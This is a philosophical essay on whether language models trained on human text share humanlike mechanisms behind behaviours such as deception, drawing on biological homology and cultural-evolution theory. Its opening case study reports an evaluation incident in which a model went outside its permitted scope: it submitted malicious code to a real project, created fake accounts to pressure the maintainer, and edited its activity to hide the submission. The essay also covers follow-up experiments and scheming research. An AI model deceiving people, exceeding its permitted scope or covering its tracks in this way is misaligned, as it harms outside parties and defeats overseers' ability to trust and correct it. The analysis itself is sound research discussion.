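# Whether imitation learning transmits mechanisms as common descent transmits homologous traits

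## Humanlike strategy in systems trained on human text

Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People increasingly use them as agents that run programs, browse the web and send messages in pursuit of a task. Some of what these agents do resembles human strategic behavior, which is behavior that serves an aim by taking account of what others believe or will do. They bluff in games, mislead people and sometimes hide what they are doing. When two related species act alike, biologists often infer that both rely on similar mechanisms inherited from a common ancestor. Language models share no ancestor with humans, but they learned from an enormous quantity of text that humans wrote. It is an open question whether this kind of learning also justifies inferring similar mechanisms from similar behavior.

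### A test in July 2026

One case shows how closely a model's strategy can resemble a human's. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of several of them. Each had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 turned instead to a real software project on the public internet and submitted malicious code to it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the software, into accepting the code. UK AISI's earlier *Incident Report* adds that when someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its previous activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused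 the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Such episodes were rare. UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of its 43 runs. The conditions were unusual. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and in some runs the model concluded from a faulty task description that no permitted solution existed. Still, nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and in other runs it went outside the permitted scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

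A person who did this would have to want the code accepted, guess that a maintainer gives in when several people seem to agree, keep his invented supporters separate from himself, and notice that his old posts might expose him. It is hard to describe the episode without attributing the same thoughts to the model, but whether it had them depends on what happened inside it.

### From text to assistant

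Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they show the model a very large body of text and train it to predict each next piece, called a token (a word or part of a word). The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, written together as θ. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, … , the training procedure adjusts θ so as to make this sum small:

−Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, … , xₜ₋₁)

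Here p_θ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Repeated over trillions of tokens, small corrections to the model yield a system that can continue a news article, a chess game or a quarrel on a web forum. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce recorded behavior.

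The resulting base model continues documents but has no particular tendency to help anyone. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Developers give it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the same network to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). Much of this is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, whether or not any human example of that behavior exists.

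An observer sees only such a system's output, which may be a text, a command, or a move in a game. Its mechanism is the organized set of parts and operations inside it that produce the output. Different mechanisms can produce the same output. On a shelf, a pendulum clock, driven by a falling weight and paced by a swinging rod, can agree all day with a quartz clock, in which a circuit counts the vibrations of a battery-powered crystal. Someone who reads only the dials can't tell which clock is which, and doesn't need to know to tell the time there. But on a ship in rough weather, the pendulum clock becomes useless while the quartz clock keeps time.

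Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, make the same point with arithmetic. One system might use a table of memorized sums, and another a general procedure for adding. Their answers are identical for every sum in the table but differ for any sum outside it.

### The continuity argument

Many people find it natural to explain the model's conduct as they would explain a person's. The reasoning behind that habit seldom appears in full, but it can take this form:

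1. The model learned its behavior from people, whose writing is full of schemes and lies and of explanations of why someone schemed or lied.
2. People who behave this way do so by forming an intention and by modeling what is in other minds.
3. When a learner has taken a behavior from a source, and the behavior looks the same in both, the explanation that holds for the source is the natural one for the learner.
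4. So the model, too, formed an intention and modeled the maintainer's mind.

The first premise is largely safe, though it may not cover whatever reinforcement learning adds. The second is true of most planned deceit, but people also mislead by rote, as when a salesman recites a pitch he stopped thinking about years ago. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which its defenders support in two quite different ways.

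There is evidence that human traits turn up in models that nobody built to have them. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shows humanlike patterns of cognitive consistency (people's tendency to bring their attitudes into line with what they have just done), and that free choice moderates the effect. The paper states the continuity view when it concludes that language is "sufficient to transmit the characteristic to AI models". It also concedes that nobody can currently tell how closely the model's behavior reflects the deeper mechanisms behind the human tendency. Its results therefore establish that a pattern of behavior passed from people to the model, which is the starting point of the third premise, but not whether the mechanism behind it passed on too.

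The other support is an argument about what good prediction requires. Marks and colleagues give a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model finishes the story by having David give a lukewarm reference that spoils her chances. They argue that continuing such a text well requires representing what Linda believes and what David wants, and that a system tracking only which words tend to follow which would soon become incoherent. This is a better argument because it gives a reason why training on text should produce something like mind-modeling inside the network, but it does not show how closely the mechanism resembles the human one. Marks and colleagues also attribute the beliefs and goals to the characters, and allow that it "may be fraught" to attribute them to the network that writes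 the story.

### What training fits and what descent passes on

The objection to the third premise starts from a difference in what common descent and imitation learning transmit. A fox cub inherits its parents' genes, and from them it grows eyes, nerves and muscles of the same design as theirs. When it later stalks a mouse as its mother did, there is therefore good reason to think that similar mechanisms are at work. A language model is instead trained on human text, which is comparable to a record of the mother's hunts. The text contains what people's thinking produced, but not the brains that did the thinking.

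The formula used to score a network during training includes only the text and the probabilities the network assigned to it. It has no term for how the writer arrived at the words or how the network arrived at its probabilities. Two networks that assign the same probabilities therefore get the same score, even if they compute them differently.

Two papers from 2026 question nearly the same inference from language to thought. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people have long treated fluent language as evidence of thought, since until recently only thinking beings produced it, and that language models disrupt this practical association. *LLMorphism* (2026) accepts the observation that a model's language resembles human language but questions treating that resemblance as evidence of similar cognition.

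This objection removes a reason for confidence that the mechanisms are the same, but it doesn't prove that they differ. A model trained on human text may still arrive at the human mechanism, and probably will if that mechanism is the easiest one for it to learn. Nor does the objection justify dismissing the model's abilities. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a system which works differently from a human must lack real competence. Their warning applies to deceit as much as to addition, since a model could reliably mislead people in many settings by means that no human uses. They also consider the reply that human cognition is the right standard for a system trained on human data. They accept it as a starting point for investigation, but not as a condition that a system must meet before anyone may credit it with a capacity.

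### Schemes in the text, and the actor who performs them

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), which came from the same institute a year before the July test, presents both sides of the question. It examines the evidence for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of aims that a system's developers or users do not share. It concedes much to the continuity side. People devise many schemes to deceive others and to gain resources or power, and the training data include descriptions of those schemes. It seems reasonable to Summerfield and colleagues to assume that models can copy and generalize them, as they do other complicated plans, and that the safety training developers add afterwards may be partial, superficial or easy to reverse.

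Their caution comes from the history of attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers reported that chimpanzees and a gorilla had learned to sign in something like sentences. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without knowing it. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in much of the work on scheming up to 2025: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, and scenarios that strongly encouraged the bad behavior. They concede that the parallel fails in one respect, since the abilities of AI systems grow quickly and those of chimpanzees do not. They note only in passing that chimpanzees, our near relatives by descent, never mastered language, and that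 the first nonhuman system to do so was a machine with no kinship to us.

Summerfield and colleagues compare what happens inside the model to acting. A skilled actor can play a gangster or a charlatan and can improvise in unscripted situations. The audience learns very little from this about what the actor believes or wants, and they add that the performance does not predict how the actor will behave outside the fiction. In their view, a model has no single character of its own and takes on whichever role the prompt suggests.

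Marks and colleagues also liken the model to an actor or an author, but draw nearly the opposite lesson. In their account, post-training settles the model into one role, the Assistant, which users meet in every conversation. If an actor always plays the same part, anyone who has to deal with that part should study it and can ignore the actor's private wishes. The comparison settles little by itself, because the right lesson depends on how stable the role is across settings, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

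The July test meets some of the 2025 objections, because the maintainer was a real person and nobody wrote a story in which deceit was the only way out. It does not meet Summerfield and colleagues' objection that misleading someone with false information is not enough for deception. They also require the deceiver to privately hold an accurate representation of how things are, so whether a model deceives depends on its internal mechanism as well as its output. The fake accounts were certainly false as output, but it is much less clear what the model represented to itself, since its written reasoning often described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise.

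### From one deception to the next

What we can predict from a single deception depends on how we explain it. Someone who learns that a colleague invented three strangers to push through a piece of work will also stop trusting his expense claims, because they take the act as evidence of his character. Marks and colleagues think that models sometimes follow this pattern. They cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, and they observe that a person who does one is more likely to do the other. But if Mythos 5 has only a strong tendency to persist at hard tasks and a set of social maneuvers learned from text, the fake accounts would be a reason to expect trouble on other long and frustrating tasks, but only weak evidence about whether the model gives honest medical advice.

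The institute's follow-up experiments show that the human pattern is an uncertain guide. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code, this time in a fully simulated setting. They edited the summary it relied on of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model answered more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But when allowed to continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in only three of 25 samples.

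A person's answer to the question "would this hurt someone?" is usually some guide to what he will do next, but Mythos 5's answer was almost no guide. People also rationalize, and Järviniemi and colleagues borrow the psychologists' term "motivated reasoning" for what they saw, partly because every plainly invalid justification they catalogued favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They also offer a less human possibility, that the model's safety training took hold when it answers questions but carried over poorly to long tasks. The behavior they recorded is compatible with both. It was not limited to one transcript. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs. But all of those scenarios were hacking challenges, and the researchers offer no evidence about other kinds of work. Extending the finding to a negotiation or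 a tax return requires some view of the mechanism.

Biologists distinguish two classic ways such a resemblance can arise. Homology is similarity that two lineages inherited from a common ancestor, as with the forelimb bones of humans and bats. Homoplasy is similarity they did not inherit from a common ancestor, as with the wings of birds and insects. Because of how inheritance works, homology gives some support for inferring similar mechanisms from similar behavior, while homoplasy gives much less. A language model fits neither category well. Its resemblance to people is no coincidence, since it learned from what they wrote, but it learned through text and did not descend from them.

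## How shared ancestry supports conclusions about mechanism

### Sameness by descent

A human arm, a cat's foreleg, a whale's flipper and a bat's wing do different jobs and look quite different, but their bones follow the same plan, with a single bone nearest the body, then a pair of bones, then a wrist and digits. Anatomists had worked out many such correspondences before anyone could explain them. Griffiths, in *Evo-Devo Meets the Mind*, recalls that Richard Owen defined a homologue in 1843 as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". Owen thought these correspondences existed because animals follow ideal archetypes, an explanation Darwin replaced with descent from common ancestors.

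The definition of homology has included common ancestry ever since. In *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, Krickel and Goddu give the standard version, which also requires an unbroken line of ancestors with the trait connecting each species to the common ancestor.

Homoplasy often arises through convergence, in which separate lineages face similar problems and evolve similar traits independently. Biologists use a narrower term, parallelism, when the lineages start from the same inherited developmental resources. A dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin have much the same streamlined shape because moving fast through water favored it in both lineages. Dolphins descend from land mammals and did not inherit the shape from an ancestor they share with sharks.

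A claim of homology has to specify the trait. Bats and birds both inherited forelimbs from an early four-limbed ancestor, so their wings are homologous as forelimbs. But that ancestor could not fly, and the two lineages evolved wings separately, so they are homoplastic as wings. Ereshefsky (2007), in *Psychological categories as homologies*, holds that the word "wing" covers four separate homologies: the wings of birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects. Philosophers often call such traits analogous, meaning that they share a function but not an origin.

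Traits are therefore homologous because they have a common origin, and resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient. An actor's double, for example, can look just like the actor without being related. Ereshefsky gives an example of homologous behaviors that look different. Males of different species of *Tilapia*, a kind of fish, wag their tails in visibly different ways during courtship, but ethologists, who study animal behavior, treat the movements as one behavior because they occur at the same place in the courtship sequence. Resemblance can still be evidence that two traits have a common origin.

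### From an ancestor to its descendants

We can infer from shared ancestry that two descendants have the same mechanism if their common ancestor had it, reproduction passed it on without a break in both lineages, and neither lineage later changed enough to replace it. If these conditions hold, both descendants have the mechanism whether or not they still behave alike.

In practice, nobody can examine the ancestor, so researchers reason backward from one living species to the ancestor and then forward to another. To do this, they need a rule for choosing among possible histories. Under one such rule, cladistic parsimony, they choose the history that requires the fewest changes of state along the branches of the family tree. The entry on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with birds. All living birds have wings, and a history in which their common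 ancestor had wings requires fewer changes than one in which wings evolved many times.

The primatologist Frans de Waal applied this reasoning to the mind. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so because they feel empathy. If both species inherited the behavior and the feeling from their common ancestor, no change needs explaining. If chimpanzees comfort their young for some other reason, at least one lineage must have changed its psychology while keeping the behavior. De Waal concluded that chimpanzees probably feel empathy, and coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike traits in other animals.

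Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, agrees that de Waal's hypothesis is more parsimonious in the cladistic sense, but doubts that this makes it more probable. He uses the law of likelihood, which says that evidence favors one hypothesis over another exactly when the first makes the evidence more probable than the second does. On this approach, the fact that humans have a trait raises the probability that chimpanzees have it too, but does not necessarily make that probability high.

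### How much one relative reveals about another

A small model illustrates the difference. Suppose that a common ancestor had some trait with probability 0.5. One lineage leads from it to humans and another to chimpanzees. Each lineage has a probability of 0.1 of ending in the opposite state from the ancestor, whether by losing the trait or gaining it, and the two change independently.

Now we learn that humans have the trait. Since the ancestor was equally likely to have it or not, and since gains are as likely as losses, the probability that the ancestor had it goes up to 0.9. Chimpanzees can then have the trait in two ways. Either the ancestor had it and their lineage kept it, or the ancestor lacked it and their lineage gained it:

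0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Finding the trait in humans therefore raises the probability that chimpanzees have it from 0.5 to 0.82. If the probability of change in each lineage were 0.4, it would rise only to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two species had no common ancestor and nothing else connected them, it would stay at 0.5 however faithfully each lineage preserved its traits.

For any change probability e, the result is

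(1 − e)² + e² = ½ + ½(1 − 2e)²

The second term on the right is ancestry's contribution, and it shrinks quickly as e increases. The total is 0.68 at e = 0.2 and 0.58 at e = 0.3. At e = 0.5 ancestry contributes nothing, because each lineage's present state no longer depends on its starting state.

A trait can change in any lineage given enough time. Suppose a trait has two possible states and a 0.1 chance of switching between them in each stretch of time. The chance that a lineage differs from its starting point is 0.18 after two stretches and about 0.42 after eight. Two species that each lie eight stretches from their common ancestor have the same state with a probability of about 0.51, so knowing one species' state is almost no help in predicting the other's. Shared ancestry is therefore stronger evidence of a shared trait when the species are closely related or the trait changes slowly.

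The starting probability also matters. If the change probability is still 0.1 but the ancestor had only a 0.01 chance of having the trait, then before anyone looks at humans, the chance that chimpanzees have it is about 0.11, nearly all of it from the possibility of a later gain. Learning that humans have the trait raises that chance to about 0.17. This is evidence that chimpanzees have it too, as Sober says it should be, but they still probably lack it.

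A trait's presence in humans can even be evidence against its presence in chimpanzees. Sober stresses that a common cause makes a match more likely than separate causes only under certain empirical assumptions, and that some assumptions reverse the result. In the model, this happens if the chimpanzee lineage has a 0.7 chance of ending in the opposite state from the one it started in, while the human lineage's chance stays at 0.1. The probability that chimpanzees have the trait is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, lower than if we knew nothing about humans. Few real traits are likely to behave like that. Still, ancestry supports the inference because most traits, over moderate stretches of time, are more likely to persist than to flip, which is an empirical fact and not a law of logic.

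The calculation also depends on which trait is being considered. Comforting the young and feeling empathy are different traits, and they may change at different rates. For example, the probability of change might be 0.1 for the behavior and 0.4 for the psychology behind it. Shared ancestry would then give good grounds for expecting the behavior in a relative, but very weak grounds for expecting the psychology.

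The gap appears in research on deception in chimpanzees. In experiments from 2006, an experimenter took food away on seeing or hearing a chimpanzee reach for it, and the chimpanzees came to choose approaches that the experimenter could not see. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some researchers conclude that the animals form beliefs about what the experimenter sees, while others think they only learned which of the experimenter's movements go with losing food. This dispute over mechanism persists even though humans and chimpanzees are closely related and both hide things from rivals.

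Sober proposes to learn more by examining two responses together. If a single inner state, such as a belief about what the experimenter can perceive, causes both silent reaching and hidden reaching, the two should tend to occur together even when the situation is held constant. If each response is linked to the situation separately, they should not. Such data provide direct evidence about the mechanism, while ancestry provides only a starting estimate.

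### Why homology supports extrapolation

The starting estimate can still be good, and Griffiths uses what he calls the argument from causal depth to explain why it should be better for homologous traits than for analogous ones. Analogous traits have similar functions, while homologous traits work by similar mechanisms even after their functions have diverged. Psychologists study mechanisms, and a task can usually be performed in several ways, so psychologists who want to generalize from one species to another should group traits by homology.

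Griffiths grants that we can make some predictions about two animals that independently evolved ways of detecting predators. Each must pick a signal out of noise, and each should miss more predators while it is busy with something valuable, because it then loses more by responding to a false alarm. But from this we can infer only that the output of each system will come close to the best solution. We learn little about the computations that produce the output and less about the nerve tissue that carries them out.

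He thinks fear differs between humans and chimpanzees, and that what counts as danger may have shifted between the two species. But he expects the computations that process danger to be very similar, and the brain structures behind them to be even more similar. Joseph LeDoux based his influential account of fear in the human brain largely on work with rats, which are much more distant relatives of humans than chimpanzees are. A chimpanzee's threat display looks unlike an angry human face, but the muscles underneath are more alike.

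The asymmetry exists because the two kinds of resemblance arise differently. Natural selection favors whatever performs well, so when it makes two unrelated lineages alike, it makes them alike in performance. Reproduction, by contrast, passes on a vast range of properties, including many that don't affect performance. Bats, for example, inherited the arrangement of their forelimb bones from their ancestors, although flight doesn't require that arrangement.

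Griffiths claims only that inferences from homology are more reliable than inferences from analogy, and reliable enough to do science with. He says his argument would fail if a psychological task could be performed in only one way, because any two systems that performed it would then share a mechanism, related or not. He thinks this is highly implausible for most tasks. The exception is important for language models because it would make ancestry unnecessary for inferring a shared mechanism. The argument that a model must represent what story characters believe in order to continue the story well depends on the assumption that there are few other ways to do the task.

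Wiegman (2016), in *Angry Rats and Scaredy Cats*, notes that some philosophers, including Alexander Rosenberg and Karen Neander, have misgivings about giving homology this role. Griffiths discusses Neander's objection that homology is no easier to observe than function, since judging homology also relies on inferences about evolutionary history. He accepts this but replies that anatomists reached stable agreement on subtle homologies well before they had a theory of descent, and he doubts they ever did so for functions.

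Wiegman sets aside the general dispute and raises a practical problem. Even if homologous mental traits do share deep structure, researchers still have to work out which traits correspond across species. His example is human anger, for which scientists have proposed two different counterparts. When a strange male rat enters another's territory, the resident repeatedly tries to bite the intruder's back. The intruder bites at the resident's snout, apparently to create a chance to escape. In cats, electrical stimulation of one region of the hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain, triggers unrestrained attack, which some researchers call defense and have likened to human anger. Wiegman draws on newer work on fear to argue that this defense system corresponds to human fear instead.

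Wiegman attributes the mistake to what he calls the boundary problem. Nobody can see where anger stops and fear begins the way an anatomist can see the edges of a bone, and both emotions can end in biting. Someone who reasoned from the attacking cat to the angry person would have been misled by the similar behavior into applying a sound principle to the wrong pair of traits. Wiegman also lists learning among the alternatives to homology for explaining similar behavior, because two animals that face the same task may learn the same solution.

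### Old traits with new machinery

In one respect, descent does not preserve mechanisms, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. As Krickel and Goddu point out, almost every trait has to develop anew in each individual, so reproduction passes on genes and other resources from which an embryo builds the trait again. The way a trait develops can change over generations even if the trait itself stays the same.

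Ereshefsky collects cases in which homologous traits are produced in different ways. Humans and chickens have homologous digits, but the developmental processes that form those digits are not homologous. The usual explanation is that new genes replaced old ones in the networks that control development. In his most striking example, one grasshopper species sings by rubbing its forewings with its legs, and another by rubbing its legs with its mandibles. He takes the case from the biologists Georg Striedter and Glenn Northcutt, who regard the songs as homologous and suggest that the body parts used to produce them diverged as the songs evolved.

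In developmental system drift, the genetic basis of a trait diverges while the trait itself stays the same. McColgan and DiFrisco (2024), in *Understanding developmental system drift*, review examples that include the timing system by which vertebrate embryos form their segments, the development of the vulva in nematode worms, and the gene networks that lay out the body of an insect embryo. Nobody knows how common such drift is, but McColgan and DiFrisco think it may be pervasive and warn that it makes extrapolation from laboratory animals to other species prone to error.

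They describe two main ways that related lineages can keep the same trait while its genetic causes diverge. One depends on robustness, the capacity of a system to keep working when some of its parts change. If an ancestor has two redundant mechanisms for a trait, one descendant lineage can lose the first and another can lose the second without harm to either. The trait is then identical in both lineages, but its causes no longer overlap. The other way depends on compensation. Many genes affect several traits, so when selection changes one trait, the genetic changes involved may disturb a second. Selection then favors further changes that restore the second trait. This lineage ends up with the same second trait as a related lineage that never came under that selection, but with a different genetic basis for it, while the related lineage keeps the original genes.

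Both routes exist because selection acts on what a trait does for the organism, and many arrangements of genes can do the same thing. McColgan and DiFrisco note that in theoretical models, quite different networks produce the same oscillation or the same switch. A network can therefore change as long as its output stays right.

These cases weaken the inference to different degrees. Most of them concern how an embryo builds a structure, and a digit built by unfamiliar means may still be a jointed digit that bends in the familiar way. The grasshoppers are a more serious problem for inferring mechanism from behavior, because the parts that produce the behavior have changed. They show that a different mechanism can come to produce even an inherited behavior. But we cannot judge from a single pair of species how often this occurs, and the success of work such as LeDoux's on rats suggests that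 it occurs slowly in some parts of the brain.

Homologous genes can also contribute to traits that are not homologous. The gene *Pax-6* starts eye development in both mammals and flies. The gene is homologous in the two groups, but, as Ereshefsky says, the eyes are not. *Distal-less* is a clearer case. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* mentions that this gene takes part in the development of butterfly eyespots, starfish tube feet and the limbs of four-limbed animals, although nobody thinks a butterfly's eyespot is homologous to a leg.

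Nerve cells can also match between species that behave differently. The sea slug *Tritonia* swims by bending its body up and down, while its relative *Melibe leonina* bends from side to side. *Neurochemical and Neuroanatomical Identification of Central Pattern Generator Neuron Homologues* reports a cell in *Melibe* that matches the *Tritonia* cell C2 in its chemistry and in the path of its long fiber. A shared inherited component is therefore poor evidence on its own that two whole systems work alike or do the same thing.

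### Saying what stayed the same

One response is to judge homology separately at each level. Human and chicken digits are homologous as digits but not as products of a developmental process. *Pax-6* is homologous as a gene in flies and mammals, but the eyes it helps to build are not homologous as eyes. Ereshefsky treats behavior as a separate level, so a song can be homologous even if no particular body part is. This approach removes the apparent contradictions but weakens the inference, because evidence of common descent at one level no longer establishes common descent at the level beneath. Each level changes at its own rate and needs a separate calculation.

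Striedter and Northcutt hold that adult, embryonic and genetic homologies need separate treatment. Some biologists think this separation goes too far. *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates* argues that Striedter and Northcutt reach their conclusion by demanding strict similarity between mechanisms, and that anatomists could not recognize the same body plan across millions of years if everything underlying it had changed. This objection has some force, because when a body plan persists that long, something in its development likely persists too, though the body plan alone does not show what.

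DiFrisco, Love and Wagner have proposed an answer, which they call a character identity mechanism. Krickel and Goddu compare it to the knot in a bow tie. One side of the bow tie represents the many processes that can activate the mechanism, which can vary or substitute for one another. The other side represents the many possible outcomes, such as limbs of different shapes and sizes. The knot is a compact mechanism that every path between the two sides must pass through. Nothing else in the embryo can do its work, so an individual in which it fails does not develop the trait and will probably die without offspring. Selection therefore preserves the mechanism while the processes and outcomes on either side change.

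The insect gene *Ultrabithorax* shows what such a mechanism controls. When experimenters switch it off, the insect grows a forewing in place of its hindwing. The gene determines which kind of wing develops there, while other processes determine the hindwing's color and exact shape. In vertebrates, the candidate mechanism for limbs is a set of signaling centers in the limb bud, the small outgrowth from which a limb forms. The centers sustain one another and together give loosely organized tissue the basic layout of a limb, which later processes make into an arm or a wing.

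If this account is right, the inference from ancestry is safest for the knot. We should expect related species to share it, but to differ much more in what comes before and after it. The shared part may also be limited, since the mechanism that makes a bat's wing and a human arm both forelimbs does not explain how a bat flies. *Spatially and Temporally Distributed Complexity* does not rule such mechanisms out, but it finds no reason to assume in advance that every recognizable organ has one regulatory module of its own. The regulatory system may be organized quite differently from the body, so researchers have to study the two independently.

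In *The Causal Homology Concept* (2022), Otsuka defines homology as "a correspondence of developmental mechanisms due to common ancestry" and uses causal graphs to make "correspondence" precise. In a causal graph, points stand for variables, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable influences the second. Two graphs are isomorphic if their points can be paired so that every arrow in either graph has a counterpart in the other. Suppose that in one species a gene affects a signal, and the signal affects the growth of a tissue. If another species has a counterpart of each, connected in the same order, the two graphs are isomorphic. They would not be if the second species also had a direct arrow from gene to growth. The influences need not be equally strong, so a long limb and a short one can have the same graph.

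Otsuka's definition requires that two diagrams match and that they match because of common ancestry, which excludes lineages that arrived at the same wiring independently. Both requirements matter for the grasshoppers, if we extend the idea from development to the production of behavior. In a coarse diagram, both insects rub one body part against another, producing a vibration that makes a song. If we label the particular parts, the diagrams still have the same shape, but a forewing in one and a leg in the other are not counterparts by descent. Whether the two insects share a mechanism therefore depends on how finely we draw the diagrams.

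If homologous traits are defined as traits with the same inherited causal structure, it follows trivially that they share a mechanism. The uncertainty is then about whether the traits are homologous, which nobody can establish from outward resemblance, or even from a family tree, without some knowledge of their causal structure. Someone who knows only that two species are related and behave alike can still only estimate the probability that they share a mechanism, and that probability still depends on how fast mechanisms change.

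### What imitation would have to do

Imitation learning could support the same kind of inference if it met comparable conditions. The first is that the source being imitated, like the ancestor, must have the mechanism. For planned deceit, this means the relevant text must come from people who were planning deceit when they wrote it. Some of it does. But many lies in print were written by novelists, who invented a liar and were deceiving nobody. Many others appear in reports by journalists or victims, and describing a fraud involves different thinking from committing one.

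The claim also has to specify a level of detail. A model and a person might both use a representation of what another party believes, which would be a real match in a coarse diagram of how they deceive. As with the grasshoppers, evidence for that match would not by itself show a match at a finer level, such as in how they form the representation, keep it separate from their own beliefs, or use it to guide action.

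The inference also requires that later changes leave the mechanism in place. Post-training adjusts the pretrained network by rewarding outputs, much as selection does. It could therefore keep a behavior while replacing the mechanism that produces it, or keep a mechanism while putting it to new uses. The probability that post-training changes the mechanism would be the model's change probability in the calculation above, and nobody has a general estimate of it.

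The hardest condition concerns the link between source and learner. In the worked example, chimpanzees have the trait with probability 0.82 if humans have it and 0.18 if humans lack it. That difference makes the human case informative. If two populations wrote identical text, one by human thinking and the other by a quite different process, a developer who trained a network on either text with the same settings would get the same network. The chance that the network contains the human mechanism may be high or low, but it is the same in both cases, because the process behind the text can affect the learner only through the text. For imitation to pass on a mechanism, human thinking has to leave marks in writing that other processes would not leave, and the learner has to reproduce those marks by rebuilding the mechanism instead of finding another way to produce them.

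## What counts as inheritance when only behavior is copied

People, much like language models, learn from others' behavior without observing the mental activity behind it. A child picks up a word, a joke or a way of tying shoelaces this way. Researchers who study culture have argued for decades about what the learner inherits in such cases.

### Triggering and copying

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the argument its modern form in 1976. He proposed that culture consists of memes, items such as tunes and catchphrases that pass from person to person by imitation, much as genes pass from parent to offspring. The anthropologist Dan Sperber became one of the best-known critics of this idea. Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, argued that two items can be very similar, and a chain of causes can link them, without one having inherited anything from the other.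 He set three conditions for inheritance:

1. The source helps to cause the copy.
2. The copy resembles the source in the respects that matter.
3. The information that makes the copy resemble the source comes from the source.

Contagious laughter meets only the first two conditions. When one person's laugh sets off another's, the first laugh causes the second and sounds like it, but the second person already knew how to laugh. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, describe the first laugh as a trigger and not a model. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, who defends memes against Sperber, agrees in *Gene and Meme* (2024) that people who laugh because others are laughing produce their own laugh, unless they are deliberately mimicking someone.

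Most learning mixes copying and reconstruction. Claidière and colleagues give the example of a child who learns the word "dog". She can imitate the sound she hears, but she has to work out from a few encounters that the word covers terriers and other dogs but not cats. The proportions vary with what people are learning. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, consider first names to be largely copied and oral stories largely reconstructed.

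Blackmore describes two drawings that Sperber used to illustrate the difference, a random scribble and a slightly wonky five-pointed star. If each person in a line copies the previous person's drawing, the scribble degenerates, while the star drifts toward the familiar shape. Dawkins observed that a stranger could probably put the scribbles in the order they were drawn, but not the stars. People copy the accidents in each scribble, but they leave them out of the stars because they already know what a star looks like.

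Sperber concludes from this that the people in the line are not really copying the star. Blackmore sides with the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks the test is whether the message is new to the recipient. A newspaper reader needs to know English already, but still learns the election result from the newspaper. This is a good reply about messages, but it does not extend to the reader's ability to understand English, which the newspaper did not supply.

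A network that starts training from random numbers has no built-in behavior, such as laughter, for training to trigger. If it learns only from text and comes to use the word "red" as English speakers do, most of the information behind that match must have come from the text. By contrast, Claidière and colleagues think that children agree on what counts as a typical red partly because human color vision makes some reds stand out. A language model may therefore meet Sperber's third condition more easily than a child does. But this holds only for features specific to people. If any system that predicted text well would develop a certain mechanism, finding it in both humans and models would not show that models had inherited it.

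### A gene on paper

In *What's the matter with memes?*, the anthropologist Robert Aunger gives a similar list. He requires causation, similarity and the transfer of information, and adds duplication, meaning that source and copy must exist side by side for some time. He tries the list on a story that supporters of memes tell. A machine reads a stretch of DNA and prints its sequence as letters on paper. Another machine reads the paper and builds the same DNA, which goes into a cell and works normally. The story raises the question of whether the printed sequence was the gene in another form.

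Aunger thinks a gene's sequence printed on paper is not itself a gene, because the printed letters cannot produce a protein in any environment. They hold information about the gene, and specialized machinery has to rebuild the gene from it. He thinks books work the same way, holding information from which readers rebuild the author's ideas in their own minds.

Rebuilding a thought from a book is much harder than rebuilding a gene from a printout. Each printed letter corresponds to exactly one component of the DNA, so a machine can rebuild the gene without interpreting anything. Words do not correspond to thoughts one to one; in Aunger's example, someone who says "I love your hairdo" may mean the opposite.

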